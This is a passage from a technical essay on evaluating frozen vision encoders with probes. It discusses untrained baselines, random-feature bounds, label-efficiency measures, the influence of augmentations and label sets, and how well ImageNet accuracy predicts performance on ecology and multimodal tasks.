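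Training made the labelled property more decodable, unless it was already perfectly decodable, and made the other two properties less decodable, though their decoding accuracy stayed above chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less decodable in some layers than before training. Training favoured shape over texture in the same way, so in both cases it favoured the property that was more decodable in the untrained networks.

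A simpler experiment without images tested whether greater reliability can overcome this preference. One feature was easy to compute, and the other required combining two inputs nonlinearly, as in the four-cluster example. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature predicted the label 80% of the time and the hard one 90%. Nonlinear probes recovered the hard feature hardly better than linear probes did.

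These results complicate subtracting the baseline from a probe's score. For colour, the difference would be zero, although the trained network's features may reveal colour perfectly. For a property that training suppressed, the difference would be negative, and the drop might reflect the network having learned that the property doesn't matter for its task. The difference measures only how training changed decodability, rather than everything the features contain. Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks with labels, but a pretext task might have similar effects. DINO's training, for example, rewards features that change little when an image's colours are distorted.

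Subtracting an untrained network's score can also miss what training added, because nearly equal scores can come from different information. Hewitt and Liang ran their small neural network probe on an untrained network that processed ELMo's basic word vectors. The probe scored 97.1%, compared with 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer. But its selectivity was 1.6 points on the untrained network and 8.8 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied much more on word identity in the untrained network.

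### Why random features work

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state a general reason why untrained networks can support accurate probes. Suppose a network outputs *d* random features, none larger than *K*, and a probe has to read *k* quantities from them, such as the positions of objects. Suppose also that each quantity is smooth enough to be a weighted average over all the random features the network might have drawn, with a mean squared weight of at most *R*². Then a linear readout with total mean squared error of at most ε exists, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

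$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\varepsilon\, \delta}$$

The proof applies the ideal weights to the *d* features drawn. For each quantity, this gives an average of *d* independent terms whose expected value is the right answer, so the expected squared error is at most *K*²*R*²/*d*. The bound follows from adding the *k* errors and applying Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its mean.

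For one quantity with *K* = 1, an error of 0.01 and a 90% chance of success, the bound is 1,000 features if *R* = 1 and 25,000 if *R* = 5. A ViT-B token has 768 features. The bound is sufficient but may not be necessary, so experiments are needed to determine whether real encoders are wide enough for this effect to dominate. The theorem guarantees only that a good readout exists, and a probe may need a great many labelled images to find it.

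### Object positions in two drawing styles

To find out how much a trained encoder adds over a random one, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and western. Each scene contains four people and two animals at exactly known positions, 12 numbers in all. The researchers fitted ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, to the class token of a frozen DINOv3 ViT-B and to that of the same architecture with random weights.

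With the same fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the trained encoder reached an *R*² of 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. The untrained features have 14 to 29 times less variance, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the same penalty lowers its score more. When the researchers chose each penalty by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the original gap came from how they fitted the probe. The untrained network did especially badly on the animals under the fixed penalty, scoring 0.17 against 0.87, and the gap on the animals remained after cross-validation.

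The researchers then looked for signs that DINOv3 had organised its features around the positions. They propose three diagnostics.

**Reverse prediction** fits the features *f*(*x*) from the positions *z*(*x*) and measures the share of the features' variance that the fit explains:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f(x) \rVert^2}$$

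Here *W* and μ are the best-fitting weights and offsets. The positions explained 0.18 of the variance in DINOv3's features and 0.02 in the untrained network's. A score of 1 is usually impossible, because 12 numbers can produce linear variation in at most 12 directions. The ceiling is the share of variance in the 12 directions along which the features vary most. If λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on are the variances along the principal directions, in descending order, and *r* is the number of independent quantities, it is

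$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \le r} \lambda_i}{\sum_{i \le d} \lambda_i}$$

In the underwater scenes, DINOv3 had a reverse score of 0.21, or 35% of its ceiling of 0.61. The untrained network reached 5% of its own ceiling.

**Spectral concentration** measures how well the positions explain the features' main directions. It takes the *r* directions with the most variance, rescales them to equal variance and averages the share of each that the positions explain. Unlike reverse prediction, it gives each of those directions equal weight.

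A **transfer** test fits a probe to one drawing style and evaluates it on the other. With averaged patch tokens, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues regard DINOv3's continued lead across styles as their strongest evidence that training matters. But correlation ignores errors of scale, and without recalibration in the new style, *R*² for DINOv3's class token fell to −58.8.

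The next table averages results over both styles, with penalties chosen by cross-validation. The features come from the class token for the transformers and from the final average-pooling layer for ResNet-50.

| Features | Positions from features, *R*² | Features from positions, *R*² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-B, trained | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
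| DINOv3 ViT-B, untrained | 0.66 | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| CLIP ViT-B, trained | 0.87 | 0.174 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| CLIP ViT-B, untrained | 0.45 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.220 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Raw pixels, 32 by 32 | 0.995 | 0.166 | 0.42 | – | – |

Raw pixels predict positions better than any encoder does. They also reach a larger fraction of their ceiling than DINOv3's class token, and an untrained ResNet-50 transfers between styles better than a trained one. The task is easy in these drawings, probably because each person and animal moves within its own lane, so the brightness in certain places is nearly enough to predict its position. DINOv3's 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that it learned where objects are from self-supervised training. But comparing it with its own untrained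 weights shows that training made positions much easier to read in that architecture.

The advantage of training is harder to dismiss in a test on celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. DINOv3's *R*² was 0.39, compared with 0.07 for an untrained network, and it reached 28% of its ceiling, compared with 7%.

### Does a small share of variance mean little knowledge?

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained encoders lie between a random feature map and what they call a linear world model, whose features vary mostly with the chosen quantities. Low scores on the diagnostics rule out a linear world model for those quantities, but they don't show that the encoder lacks knowledge of them.

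One reason is that the share of variance depends on scale. If a position has its own direction in the features and accounts for 1% of their variance, multiplying that direction by ten raises its share to about 50%. As in the example of one useful feature among a hundred noisy ones, this rescaling would help a nearest-neighbour vote but would not change the accuracy of the best linear rule.

The researchers found something similar in their own simulation. They trained small networks to report two hidden coordinates, and all of them learned to do so perfectly. Yet the coordinates explained 99% of the variance in the features when training included a penalty on large weights, and 78% when it didn't.

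A general-purpose encoder also has to represent many things besides the 12 positions tested. Position decoding improved from 0.855 in the small DINOv3 to 0.914 in the large one, while the positions' share of variance fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The smaller share probably doesn't mean that the larger model stored less information about positions. The share may also depend on how a property was learned. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which builds on Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, lists several such influences in its title.

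A large share isn't proof of knowledge either. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, DINOv3's features predicted the shapes' properties better than its untrained version's did (0.42 against 0.16), but its reverse score was lower (0.09 against 0.61). The untrained features varied along only about two directions, mostly in step with simple properties such as position and size. The researchers add that the comparison depends on how the properties are encoded as numbers, and changing the encoding reversed the result for two of six encoder-dataset pairs. Their diagnostics also give low scores to properties that an encoder represents faithfully along a curve or in directions with little variance. Causal tests are needed to show whether the model uses the positions, because none of these diagnostics can.

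### How much the labels teach the probe

A probe's score also depends on how many labelled images it is fitted to. Each ImageNet label carries about 10 bits of information, so all 1.28 million labels provide nearly 13 million bits about the categories, while three photographs per category provide about 30,000. With so many labels, a probe can learn to recognize a category by combining many weakly predictive features that the encoder never combined.

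Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split a probe's error into four parts to separate such effects. They write *R* for the error rate, with one subscript for the encoder and one for the probe. *U* stands for an encoder trained on a limited set of images and *A* for one trained by the same method on unlimited images. Φ stands for the best encoder the architecture allows. *S* stands for a probe fitted to limited labels and *F* for the best probe in the family. The error of an actual encoder and probe, *R*<sub>U,S</sub>, is the sum of four parts:

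- Encoder generalisation error, *R*<sub>U,S</sub> − *R*<sub>A,S</sub>, which comes from training the encoder on limited images.
- Probe generalisation error, *R*<sub>A,S</sub> − *R*<sub>A,F</sub>, which comes from fitting the probe to limited labels.
- Usability error, *R*<sub>A,F</sub> − *R*<sub>Φ,F</sub>, which arises because the self-supervised method doesn't make the categories as readable as the architecture would allow.
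- Approximation error, *R*<sub>Φ,F</sub>, which even the best encoder and probe of this design would make.

Training an encoder on unlimited images is impossible, so the researchers estimate the parts by changing which images the probe is fitted to and tested on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe misclassifies 24% of ImageNet's test images. A probe fitted to most of the training images and tested on the rest, which the encoder was also trained on, misclassifies 22%. The ordinary probe misclassifies 12% of its own training images, and a network of the same design trained with labels misclassifies 1% of them. The four parts are 2 points (24 − 22), 10 points (22 − 12), 11 points (12 − 1) and the remaining 1 point.

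An encoder can have low usability error without having knowledge. For example, it could give every training photograph its own feature, equal to 1 for that photograph and 0 for all others. A linear probe could then fit every training label but would learn nothing about new photographs. In the decomposition, this failure is probe generalisation error, which depends on the features as well as the number of labels.

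Dubois and colleagues applied the method to 169 encoders. Usability error was once the largest part of the total error, but it fell steadily from 2016 to 2019. Probe generalisation error is now the largest part in the best encoders, although generative ones such as MAE still have high usability error. Encoders with less of one tend to have more of the other, and this trade-off is large enough to change which encoder is best. In each of five categories, one encoder had the best linear probe with all the labels, and a different one had the best with three labelled photographs per class. The table gives both accuracies for each of these encoders, in percent.

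| Category | Best with all labels | All / three per class | Best with three per class | All / three per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 74.2 / 35.9 | MoCo v3 | 73.7 / 40.4 |
| Any convolutional network | SwAV | 76.2 / 36.9 | VICRegL | 74.8 / 56.3 |
| ViT-S | MUGS | 77.3 / 49.6 | MSN | 76.1 / 60.4 |
| Any vision transformer | MUGS, ViT-L | 80.9 / 68.5 | MSN, ViT-L | 79.9 / 69.8 |
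| Any encoder, any training data | CLIP, ViT-L | 85.0 / 62.9 | MSN, ViT-L | 79.9 / 69.8 |

The first four categories contain only encoders trained on ImageNet. SwAV beats VICRegL by 1.4 points with all the labels but loses by 19.4 points with three labels per class.

Part of the trade-off comes from the number of features, because a linear probe with more features can separate more classes but can also overfit more easily. Using 384 features instead of 1,536 from the same frozen MUGS ViT-S lowered full-label accuracy from 77.3% to 77.0% and raised three-label accuracy from 49.6% to 57.9%.

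The team trained only 14 of the 169 encoders, so its findings about design choices are mostly correlations among published models. Its estimates also require the encoder's training data to include the probe's labelled images, which excludes many tests on new datasets.

### Measures that count labels

One response is to report the whole learning curve. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's expected log loss on new images, *L*(*n*), against the number of labelled images *n*. An ordinary probe score reads this curve at a single *n*. They propose to fix a target loss ε instead and find the smallest number of labels that reaches it:

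$$n_\varepsilon = \min \{\, n : L(n) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The test used handwritten digits and three kinds of features. The first row of the table is for a network trained with labels on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the last is for an autoencoder trained without labels to compress and reconstruct the digits.

| Features | Loss, 60 labels | Loss, 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
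| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder comes first, although none of the three is close to the target. With 31,936 labels, it comes last, behind even the pixels. By then the probe has learned enough from the labels to do without an encoder.

Whitney and colleagues also propose surplus description length, which adds up the probe's loss above a target ε at every number of labels. It therefore reflects how large the loss is before the probe reaches the target, as well as how many labels the probe needs to reach it. Both measures depend on the choice of ε and on how the probe learns. Whitney and colleagues recommend setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw data, so that the target is known to be achievable.

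Description length itself needs no target. The probe predicts each label after training on all the earlier ones, and its log losses add up:

$$\mathrm{DL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid z_t, \text{examples } 1 \text{ to } t-1)$$

With logarithms to base 2, this is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the features and uses the same learning procedure. If a probe needs many labels, its early mistakes add bits even if it ends up accurate. V-information leaves out these extra bits because it assumes the best rule from the start. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes description length as an alternative to selectivity and argues that, unlike control tasks, it doesn't require careful tuning of the probe.

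*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) applied the idea to frozen vision encoders on 19 datasets. The method runs a linear probe alongside neural networks with up to seven hidden layers and shifts weight between them as the labels accumulate. This avoids fixing the probe family in advance, since a large readout gains weight only if it predicts well. Among encoders of several sizes, MAE's ViT-L had the best average rank by the accuracy of the neural-network readouts but came third by description length, behind two ResNets trained with BYOL. The differences among these three were not statistically significant.

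Li and colleagues also compared BYOL's ResNet-50 with an identical network trained from scratch on the labels. On ImageNet, learning from BYOL's features was far more efficient. On PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images, the network trained from scratch overtook the linear probe after about 150,000 labels.

Description length still needs an untrained baseline because it doesn't remove the contribution of a random network. The comparison with that baseline also depends on the number of labels. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman found almost the same part-of-speech accuracy for trained and untrained language models when the probe had plenty of labels, but the trained models were clearly better when it had fewer.

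## How the choice of labels decides what counts as knowledge

Probe accuracy also depends on which categories the probe has to tell apart, and most of the scores so far used ImageNet's 1,000. Imagine an encoder with 1,000 features, one for each category, that sets the correct category's feature to 1 and the others to 0. A linear probe and k-NN would both score 100% on ImageNet, so if ImageNet probe accuracy defined knowledge, no encoder could store more knowledge than this one.

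This encoder gives all photographs of Border terriers the same features, so no probe could use them to tell whether a dog is asleep or running, or whether it faces left or right. A probe could still predict labels that merge whole categories, such as "animal" and "vehicle", but it has to give every photograph within a category the same answer. If half the photographs in each category show the subject facing left, the probe's accuracy on direction is 50%, the same as guessing.

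### How many label sets a linear probe can fit

There are 2<sup>50,000</sup> ways to give each of 50,000 photographs, the number in ImageNet's validation set, one of two labels. A linear probe on the imaginary encoder can fit only the labellings that give every photograph in a category the same label, and there are 2<sup>1,000</sup> of those.

A real encoder usually gives every photograph different features, so a probe can fit more labellings. Cover's theorem, which the previous section used to estimate how much a probe can memorise, counts them exactly. If *N* points have *d* features each and no special alignment, a linear rule with an offset can produce this many different two-way labellings:

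$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}$$

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Every labelling of the old points that a linear rule can produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways only if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through that point reduces the dimension by one, so *C*(*N*, *d* − 1) labellings extend in both ways. Therefore *C*(*N* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d* − 1).

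For four points and two features, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For the four clusters in the earlier example, the two it cannot fit are the diagonal labelling and the same labelling with its classes swapped.

For 50,000 photographs and the 768 features of a ViT-B token, linear rules can produce about 2<sup>5,721</sup> labellings, or one in 10<sup>13,329</sup> of all possible labellings. The fraction is still tiny if mistakes are allowed. For each labelling that a linear rule produces, at most 2<sup>44,065</sup> labellings differ from it on 30% of the photographs or fewer. Multiplying the two numbers gives 2<sup>49,786</sup>, so linear rules can reach 70% accuracy on fewer than one labelling in 10<sup>64</sup>.

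The number of labellings a linear probe can fit depends only on the numbers of photographs and features, as long as the features have no special alignment. It is therefore the same for a trained DINO, an untrained network of the same width and a table that assigns 768 random numbers to each photograph. Training can only change which labellings the probe can fit. On new photographs, probe accuracy averaged over all possible labellings is 50% for every encoder, because across all labellings one photograph's label gives no information about another's. No encoder has more knowledge than any other across all label sets, so a definition based on probe accuracy needs a reason to favour some label sets.

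Random labellings are of little interest, which is a reason to restrict the definition to categories that people use or that a particular application needs. But what an encoder "knows" then depends partly on people's interests, and anyone who uses ImageNet has to defend its selection of categories. The ranking of two encoders can also reverse between two sensible label sets.

### How training selects the labels

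View-matching methods such as DINO usually alter photographs by cropping them, mirroring them and distorting their colours, which are called augmentations. If an encoder became completely insensitive to an augmentation *t*, its features would satisfy *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), and any probe would have to give both images the same label. If *t* were a mirror reflection and the labels were "facing left" and "facing right", the probe would be right about exactly one image in every mirrored pair and score 50%, however flexible it was. Real training only pushes towards complete insensitivity, and it does so at the output of the projection head, so the encoder underneath can retain more information about the augmentation.

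Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) showed this effect with handwritten digits in *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*. They trained the same network twice with MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and changed only the augmentations. A linear probe identified 99.6% of the digits when the augmentations were padding, colour inversion, rotation and cropping, and 62.1% when they were vertical flips, rotation, cropping and random patch erasing.

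The second encoder's features still formed fairly distinct clusters, but these grouped the images by line thickness and the flow of the writing. An evaluator with digit labels would conclude that this encoder had learned much less, while one interested in handwriting might prefer it. The evidence about handwriting comes from inspecting the clusters, since the images had no handwriting labels.

Augmentations can also help one category at another's expense while overall accuracy barely changes. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, Bendidi and colleagues varied the size of the crops used to train VICReg. Smaller crops raised accuracy on caterpillars, perhaps because they encouraged the network to learn texture, and lowered it on crocodiles.

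It is less clear how common such conflicts are. The team counted a category as affected if its accuracy had a significant negative correlation with that of at least one other category as an augmentation varied. Each CIFAR-100 category is compared with 99 others, so if the pairs were independent and the accuracies were pure noise, about nine in ten categories would meet this criterion by chance.

The choice of augmentations matters more for microscope images, where the differences between classes are subtle. Researchers trained encoders on images of cells, some of them treated with a drug, and sorted the features into two clusters without using labels. They measured how well the clusters matched the true treatments using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Replacing random crops with strong rotations raised the score from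 0.19 to 0.37 for the drug nocodazole and from 0.16 to 0.38 for taxol. Combining two sets of augmentations chosen with knowledge of cell biology raised the scores to 0.51 and 0.52, compared with 0.39 and 0.43 for a pretrained ResNet-101.

Bendidi and colleagues describe the choice of augmentations as a weak form of supervision. Training uses no labels, but whoever picks the augmentations decides in advance which properties, such as direction or colour, are irrelevant. A high probe score therefore partly reflects how well that decision fits the label set.

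The training photographs have a similar influence. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), Cole, Yang and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 with SimCLR on a million images from each of several collections, then fitted linear probes to each encoder. iNat21 contains photographs of 10,000 species, and Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The last row is for networks trained from scratch on all the labelled images in each collection. All figures are accuracies in percent.

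| Training images | iNat21 species | ImageNet categories | Places365 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNat21, no labels | 49.3 | 51.9 | 41.6 |
| ImageNet, no labels | 37.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 |
| Places365, no labels | 29.2 | 49.1 | 50.1 |
| Same collection as the test, with labels | 79.1 | 74.1 | 53.9 |

The two encoders have the same architecture, training method and number of training images, but one was trained on ImageNet and the other on iNat21. The ImageNet encoder scores 12.5 points higher on ImageNet's categories and 12.0 points lower on species, so we can't say which encoder stores more knowledge without specifying the labels.

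The two encoders don't seem to hold very different information, though. Concatenating their features raised species accuracy by only 1.4 points over the iNat21 encoder alone and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points from that of the ImageNet encoder alone. The best linear classifier on the concatenated features can't be worse than the best one on either half, so the small drop must come from fitting the probe.

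The quality of the training images also affects probe accuracy. When Cole and colleagues blurred the ImageNet training photographs by halving their resolution and enlarging them again, the probe's accuracy on sharp photographs fell by about 15 points. With a fourfold reduction, it fell by about 34 points. Networks trained with labels lost much less accuracy, so training without labels apparently made SimCLR's features more dependent on fine detail in the training images.

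### Coarse labels and fine ones

In the table above, the best encoder trained without labels trails the supervised network by 3.8 points on scenes, 9.7 on ImageNet and 29.8 on species. Cole and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to finer categories. To test this within one dataset, they fitted a probe to the 10,000 species, then scored its answers again at each broader level of biological classification, from genus up to kingdom, counting an answer as correct if the predicted species belonged to the right group. SimCLR and the supervised network did about equally well on kingdoms, and SimCLR fell further behind at each finer level. ImageNet and Places365 showed the same trend less strongly.

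The gap is smaller on coarse labels partly because merging categories can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse, so both scores move closer to 100%. The probe also wasn't trained on the coarse labels, and one that was might do better on them. Neither point explains why the gap on species is so large. SimCLR's age doesn't explain it either, since the newer method BYOL still trailed by about 25 points.

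One possible explanation for the decline is that SimCLR's augmentations distort colours, which often distinguish species. The researchers doubt that this fully explains it, because ImageNet shows a similar decline and SimCLR's designers tuned the augmentations on ImageNet. They suggest that contrastive training favours coarse distinctions. An encoder can usually tell one photograph from thousands of others by overall appearance, so it gains little from learning the subtle marks that separate two warblers. They did not test this hypothesis.

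A probe can also predict useful properties of an image that aren't categories, such as the distance to each point in a scene, the orientation of its surfaces or the outline of an object. These mid-level properties often change when the category doesn't. Moving the camera back from a terrier, for example, changes every distance in the scene but not the label. Training an encoder to match a close crop with a wide one could therefore help a probe predict categories but make size and distance harder to predict. Chen, Marks and Cheng (2025), in *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning*, evaluated 22 encoders on eight mid-level tasks and found only a weak correlation between mid-level and recognition performance.

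### Does ImageNet accuracy predict accuracy on other labels?

The choice of label set would matter little for ranking encoders if they kept roughly the same order on every set people care about. The largest comparison of self-supervised encoders suggests that they mostly do. Marks and colleagues scored 26 encoders on ImageNet and eleven other datasets, then compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet best predicted the order on the other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85, followed by k-NN accuracy at 0.84.

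ImageNet linear accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with k-NN accuracy on datasets whose categories were mostly different from ImageNet's, compared with 0.62 for fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy. The correlations were lower on images of ImageNet's categories in different visual styles.

Marks and colleagues found no notable difference between coarse and fine labels. This may be compatible with the seemingly contrary results on species, because they compared self-supervised encoders with each other, whereas Cole's team compared one such encoder with a network trained on labels. If finer labels hurt all self-supervised encoders by similar amounts, the encoders keep their order but fall further behind the label-trained network. Absolute scores did drop a great deal on birds and species, even where the ranking held. The granularity test also relies heavily on one collection of photographs, which the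 study labelled by family, genus and species.

ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on ecology tasks much less well. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) fitted simple classifiers to 46 frozen encoders on nine tasks, using 3.1 million images from sources such as camera traps, drones, microscopes and museum collections. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the encoders' average scores, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.55. Among encoders above 75% on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.42.

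The table shows the best encoder from six of the study's eleven model families. BioCLIP 2 learned from labelled pictures of organisms, and V-JEPA learned from video. SAM 2 learned to outline objects, and MegaDescriptor learned to recognise individual animals.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Individual belugas | Plant species, pressed specimens | Animal behaviour, drone video | Mean of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
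| SigLIP 2 | 88.9 | 3.6 | 65.2 | 58.4 | 43.5 |
| DINOv2 | 86.7 | 4.5 | 64.3 | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| BioCLIP 2 | 80.0 | 3.0 | 73.1 | 48.0 | 41.7 |
| MegaDescriptor | 49.9 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 32.3 | 20.5 |
| V-JEPA | 49.0 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| SAM 2 | 33.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 38.5 | 18.7 |

V-JEPA scores twice as high as DINOv2 at telling one beluga whale from another, though it trails by almost 38 points on ImageNet. Individual whales differ in ways that ImageNet's categories ignore, so a reversal is plausible. But both whale scores are very low, on a task where guessing would score 0.1 and the best specialised system scores 66.5. On the plankton task, every encoder in the study's overview scores between 2 and 4.2, so close to the 2.1 expected from guessing that their ranking is mostly noise.

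### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies tested different kinds of encoders. All 26 in the first learned from ImageNet's photographs and used one of two moderately sized architectures. The 46 in the second learned from photographs, captions, video or biological images, and vary widely in size and resolution. An encoder trained on pictures of organisms has an advantage on ecology tasks that its ImageNet score doesn't measure, as BioCLIP 2's result on pressed plants shows. Several datasets in the first study also consist of birds, plants and other organisms, so the subject alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The second study also includes unusual imaging methods and tasks such as identifying individuals and recognising behaviour.

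The correlation also depends on which checkpoints are included. For the best encoder from each of BioBench's eleven families, the rankings by ImageNet accuracy and by mean ecology score have a correlation of 0.92. This suggests that ImageNet accuracy separates strong families from weak ones well, although eleven hand-picked encoders are a small sample. Much of the disagreement in the full set of 46 probably comes from closer comparisons, such as those between sizes and versions of one model.

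Restricting the range of ImageNet scores lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose two scores have a linear relationship with constant scatter and a correlation of *r*. If one keeps only encoders whose ImageNet scores have a fraction *u* of the original spread, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.55, a 30% reduction in spread (*u* = 0.7) lowers the correlation to 0.42. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but the spread probably shrank by more than 30%, since the encoders above 75% cover less than 14 points of a range that runs from 34% to 89%. By the same formula, the first study's 0.85 would fall to 0.44 in a pool with 30% of the spread (*u* = 0.3). The 95% confidence interval for BioBench's 0.42 runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which is too wide to establish that the relationship weakens at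 the top. Still, anyone choosing among today's best encoders is choosing within this narrow range, so 0.42 is the relevant correlation for that choice.

The metrics also differ. Marks's team used ordinary accuracy, while most of BioBench's tasks use macro-F1, which scores each category on its missed images and false alarms, then averages the scores. A species with ten photographs therefore counts as much as one with ten thousand. Two encoders could have equal accuracy on the same images and labels but very different macro-F1 scores if one fails on the rare species.

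Stevens also reports that ImageNet puts 22% of encoder pairs in the wrong order overall and 30% above the 75% threshold. These figures come from the formula ½(1 − ρ), where ρ is Spearman's correlation. The formula is only approximate for ρ, but it is exact for Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to a τ of about 0.38, and a ρ of 0.42 to about 0.29. The error rates would then be about 31% and 36%, so the published figures are probably too low.

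Together, the studies support using ImageNet accuracy to rank similarly trained encoders on photographs of ordinary objects and organisms. They give much less support for using it to measure visual knowledge in general.

### Encoders inside multimodal models

Many encoders now supply features to a language model that answers questions about images. These multimodal models must read text, interpret charts and describe scenes, among other tasks, and no single label set represents that mixture. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probe scores predict how useful an encoder is in such a model. They combined each of 70 encoders with three small language models, which gave 210 multimodal models, and averaged each model's results on eleven benchmarks. They trained the language model and a connecting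 layer but kept the encoder frozen, so the answers depended on the same features that a probe would read.

Linear-probe accuracy had rank correlations of 0.48, 0.57 and 0.59 with these averages for the three language models. The correlations for k-NN accuracy were 0.55, 0.53 and 0.60. Nearly all methods in the study had the same computing budget, which may have put the linear probe at a disadvantage, since an earlier section showed how much the probe's score depends on how it is fitted.

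Their own method, RAVEL, reached 0.82, 0.90 and 0.83 without using category labels or fitting a classifier. For each image in a captioned set, it finds the 100 nearest neighbours by comparing patch tokens, then finds the 100 nearest neighbours of the image's caption in the language model's features. An encoder's score is the average overlap between the two lists. In effect, RAVEL replaces a fixed set of categories with the language model's measure of which scenes are alike.

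Most of RAVEL's advantage over an older version of this idea came from whitening, which rescales the features so that they vary by nearly the same amount in every direction. Whitening alone raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.78, and comparing patches instead of whole-image averages raised it further to 0.85. RAVEL may also benefit from the mix of encoders, because more than half of the 70 learned from captions and those encoders hold most of the top ranks. A measure based on captions could therefore do well partly by distinguishing them from the rest.

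In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to match images with captions for increasing lengths of time. Longer training raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%. They then gave every encoder identical multimodal training. The model whose encoder had the shortest caption training answered visual questions best, and a model whose encoder started from random weights did equally well.

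This is weaker evidence about frozen features because the multimodal training, like fine-tuning, changed the encoder's weights. But it does show that four extra points on ImageNet can make no difference to a later use of the encoder.

### Preparing for unknown labels

If nobody knows which labels an encoder will be used with, one could try to give its features a distribution that suits any of them. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue that the best choice is an isotropic Gaussian, in which the features follow a bell curve (Gaussian) with the same spread in every direction (isotropic).

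Their argument for linear probes starts with least squares. Let λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>K</sub> be the variances of *K* features along their principal directions, *N* the number of labelled images and σ<sup>2</sup> the variance of the noise in the labels. The total variance of the fitted weights is then approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\lambda_k}$$

For a fixed total of the λ's, this sum is smallest when they are all equal. If two directions each have variance 1, the sum is 2. If their variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the sum is 10.5, so the fitted weights vary about five times as much from one labelled sample to another.

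However, unstable weights don't necessarily lead to bad predictions. A direction with little variance needs a large weight, but errors in that weight are multiplied by small feature values. For ordinary least squares, the two effects cancel exactly, because any invertible linear rescaling of the features leaves the predictions unchanged. This part of the argument therefore gives no reason to expect better accuracy.

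The argument about bias is stronger. Suppose the probe includes a penalty on large weights, equivalent to adding 0.1 to each variance. In a direction with variance λ, the fit then recovers a share λ/(λ + 0.1) of the true weight. With equal variances of 1, that is 91% in both directions. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, it is 95% in the first and 50% in the second. The probe then does much worse than before on labels that depend on the second direction, and slightly better on labels that depend on the first. Equal variances therefore protect against the worst case but aren't best for every label set. Early stopping has a similar effect, which is one reason unscaled features did so badly under some of the training recipes discussed earlier.

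For nearest neighbours, Balestriero and LeCun analyse a version that averages the labels of all stored points within a small radius *r*<sub>0</sub>. When that radius is small, the squared bias over the whole feature space is approximately

$$\left(\frac{r_0^2}{K+2}\right)^2 J(p)\, \tau_g^2$$

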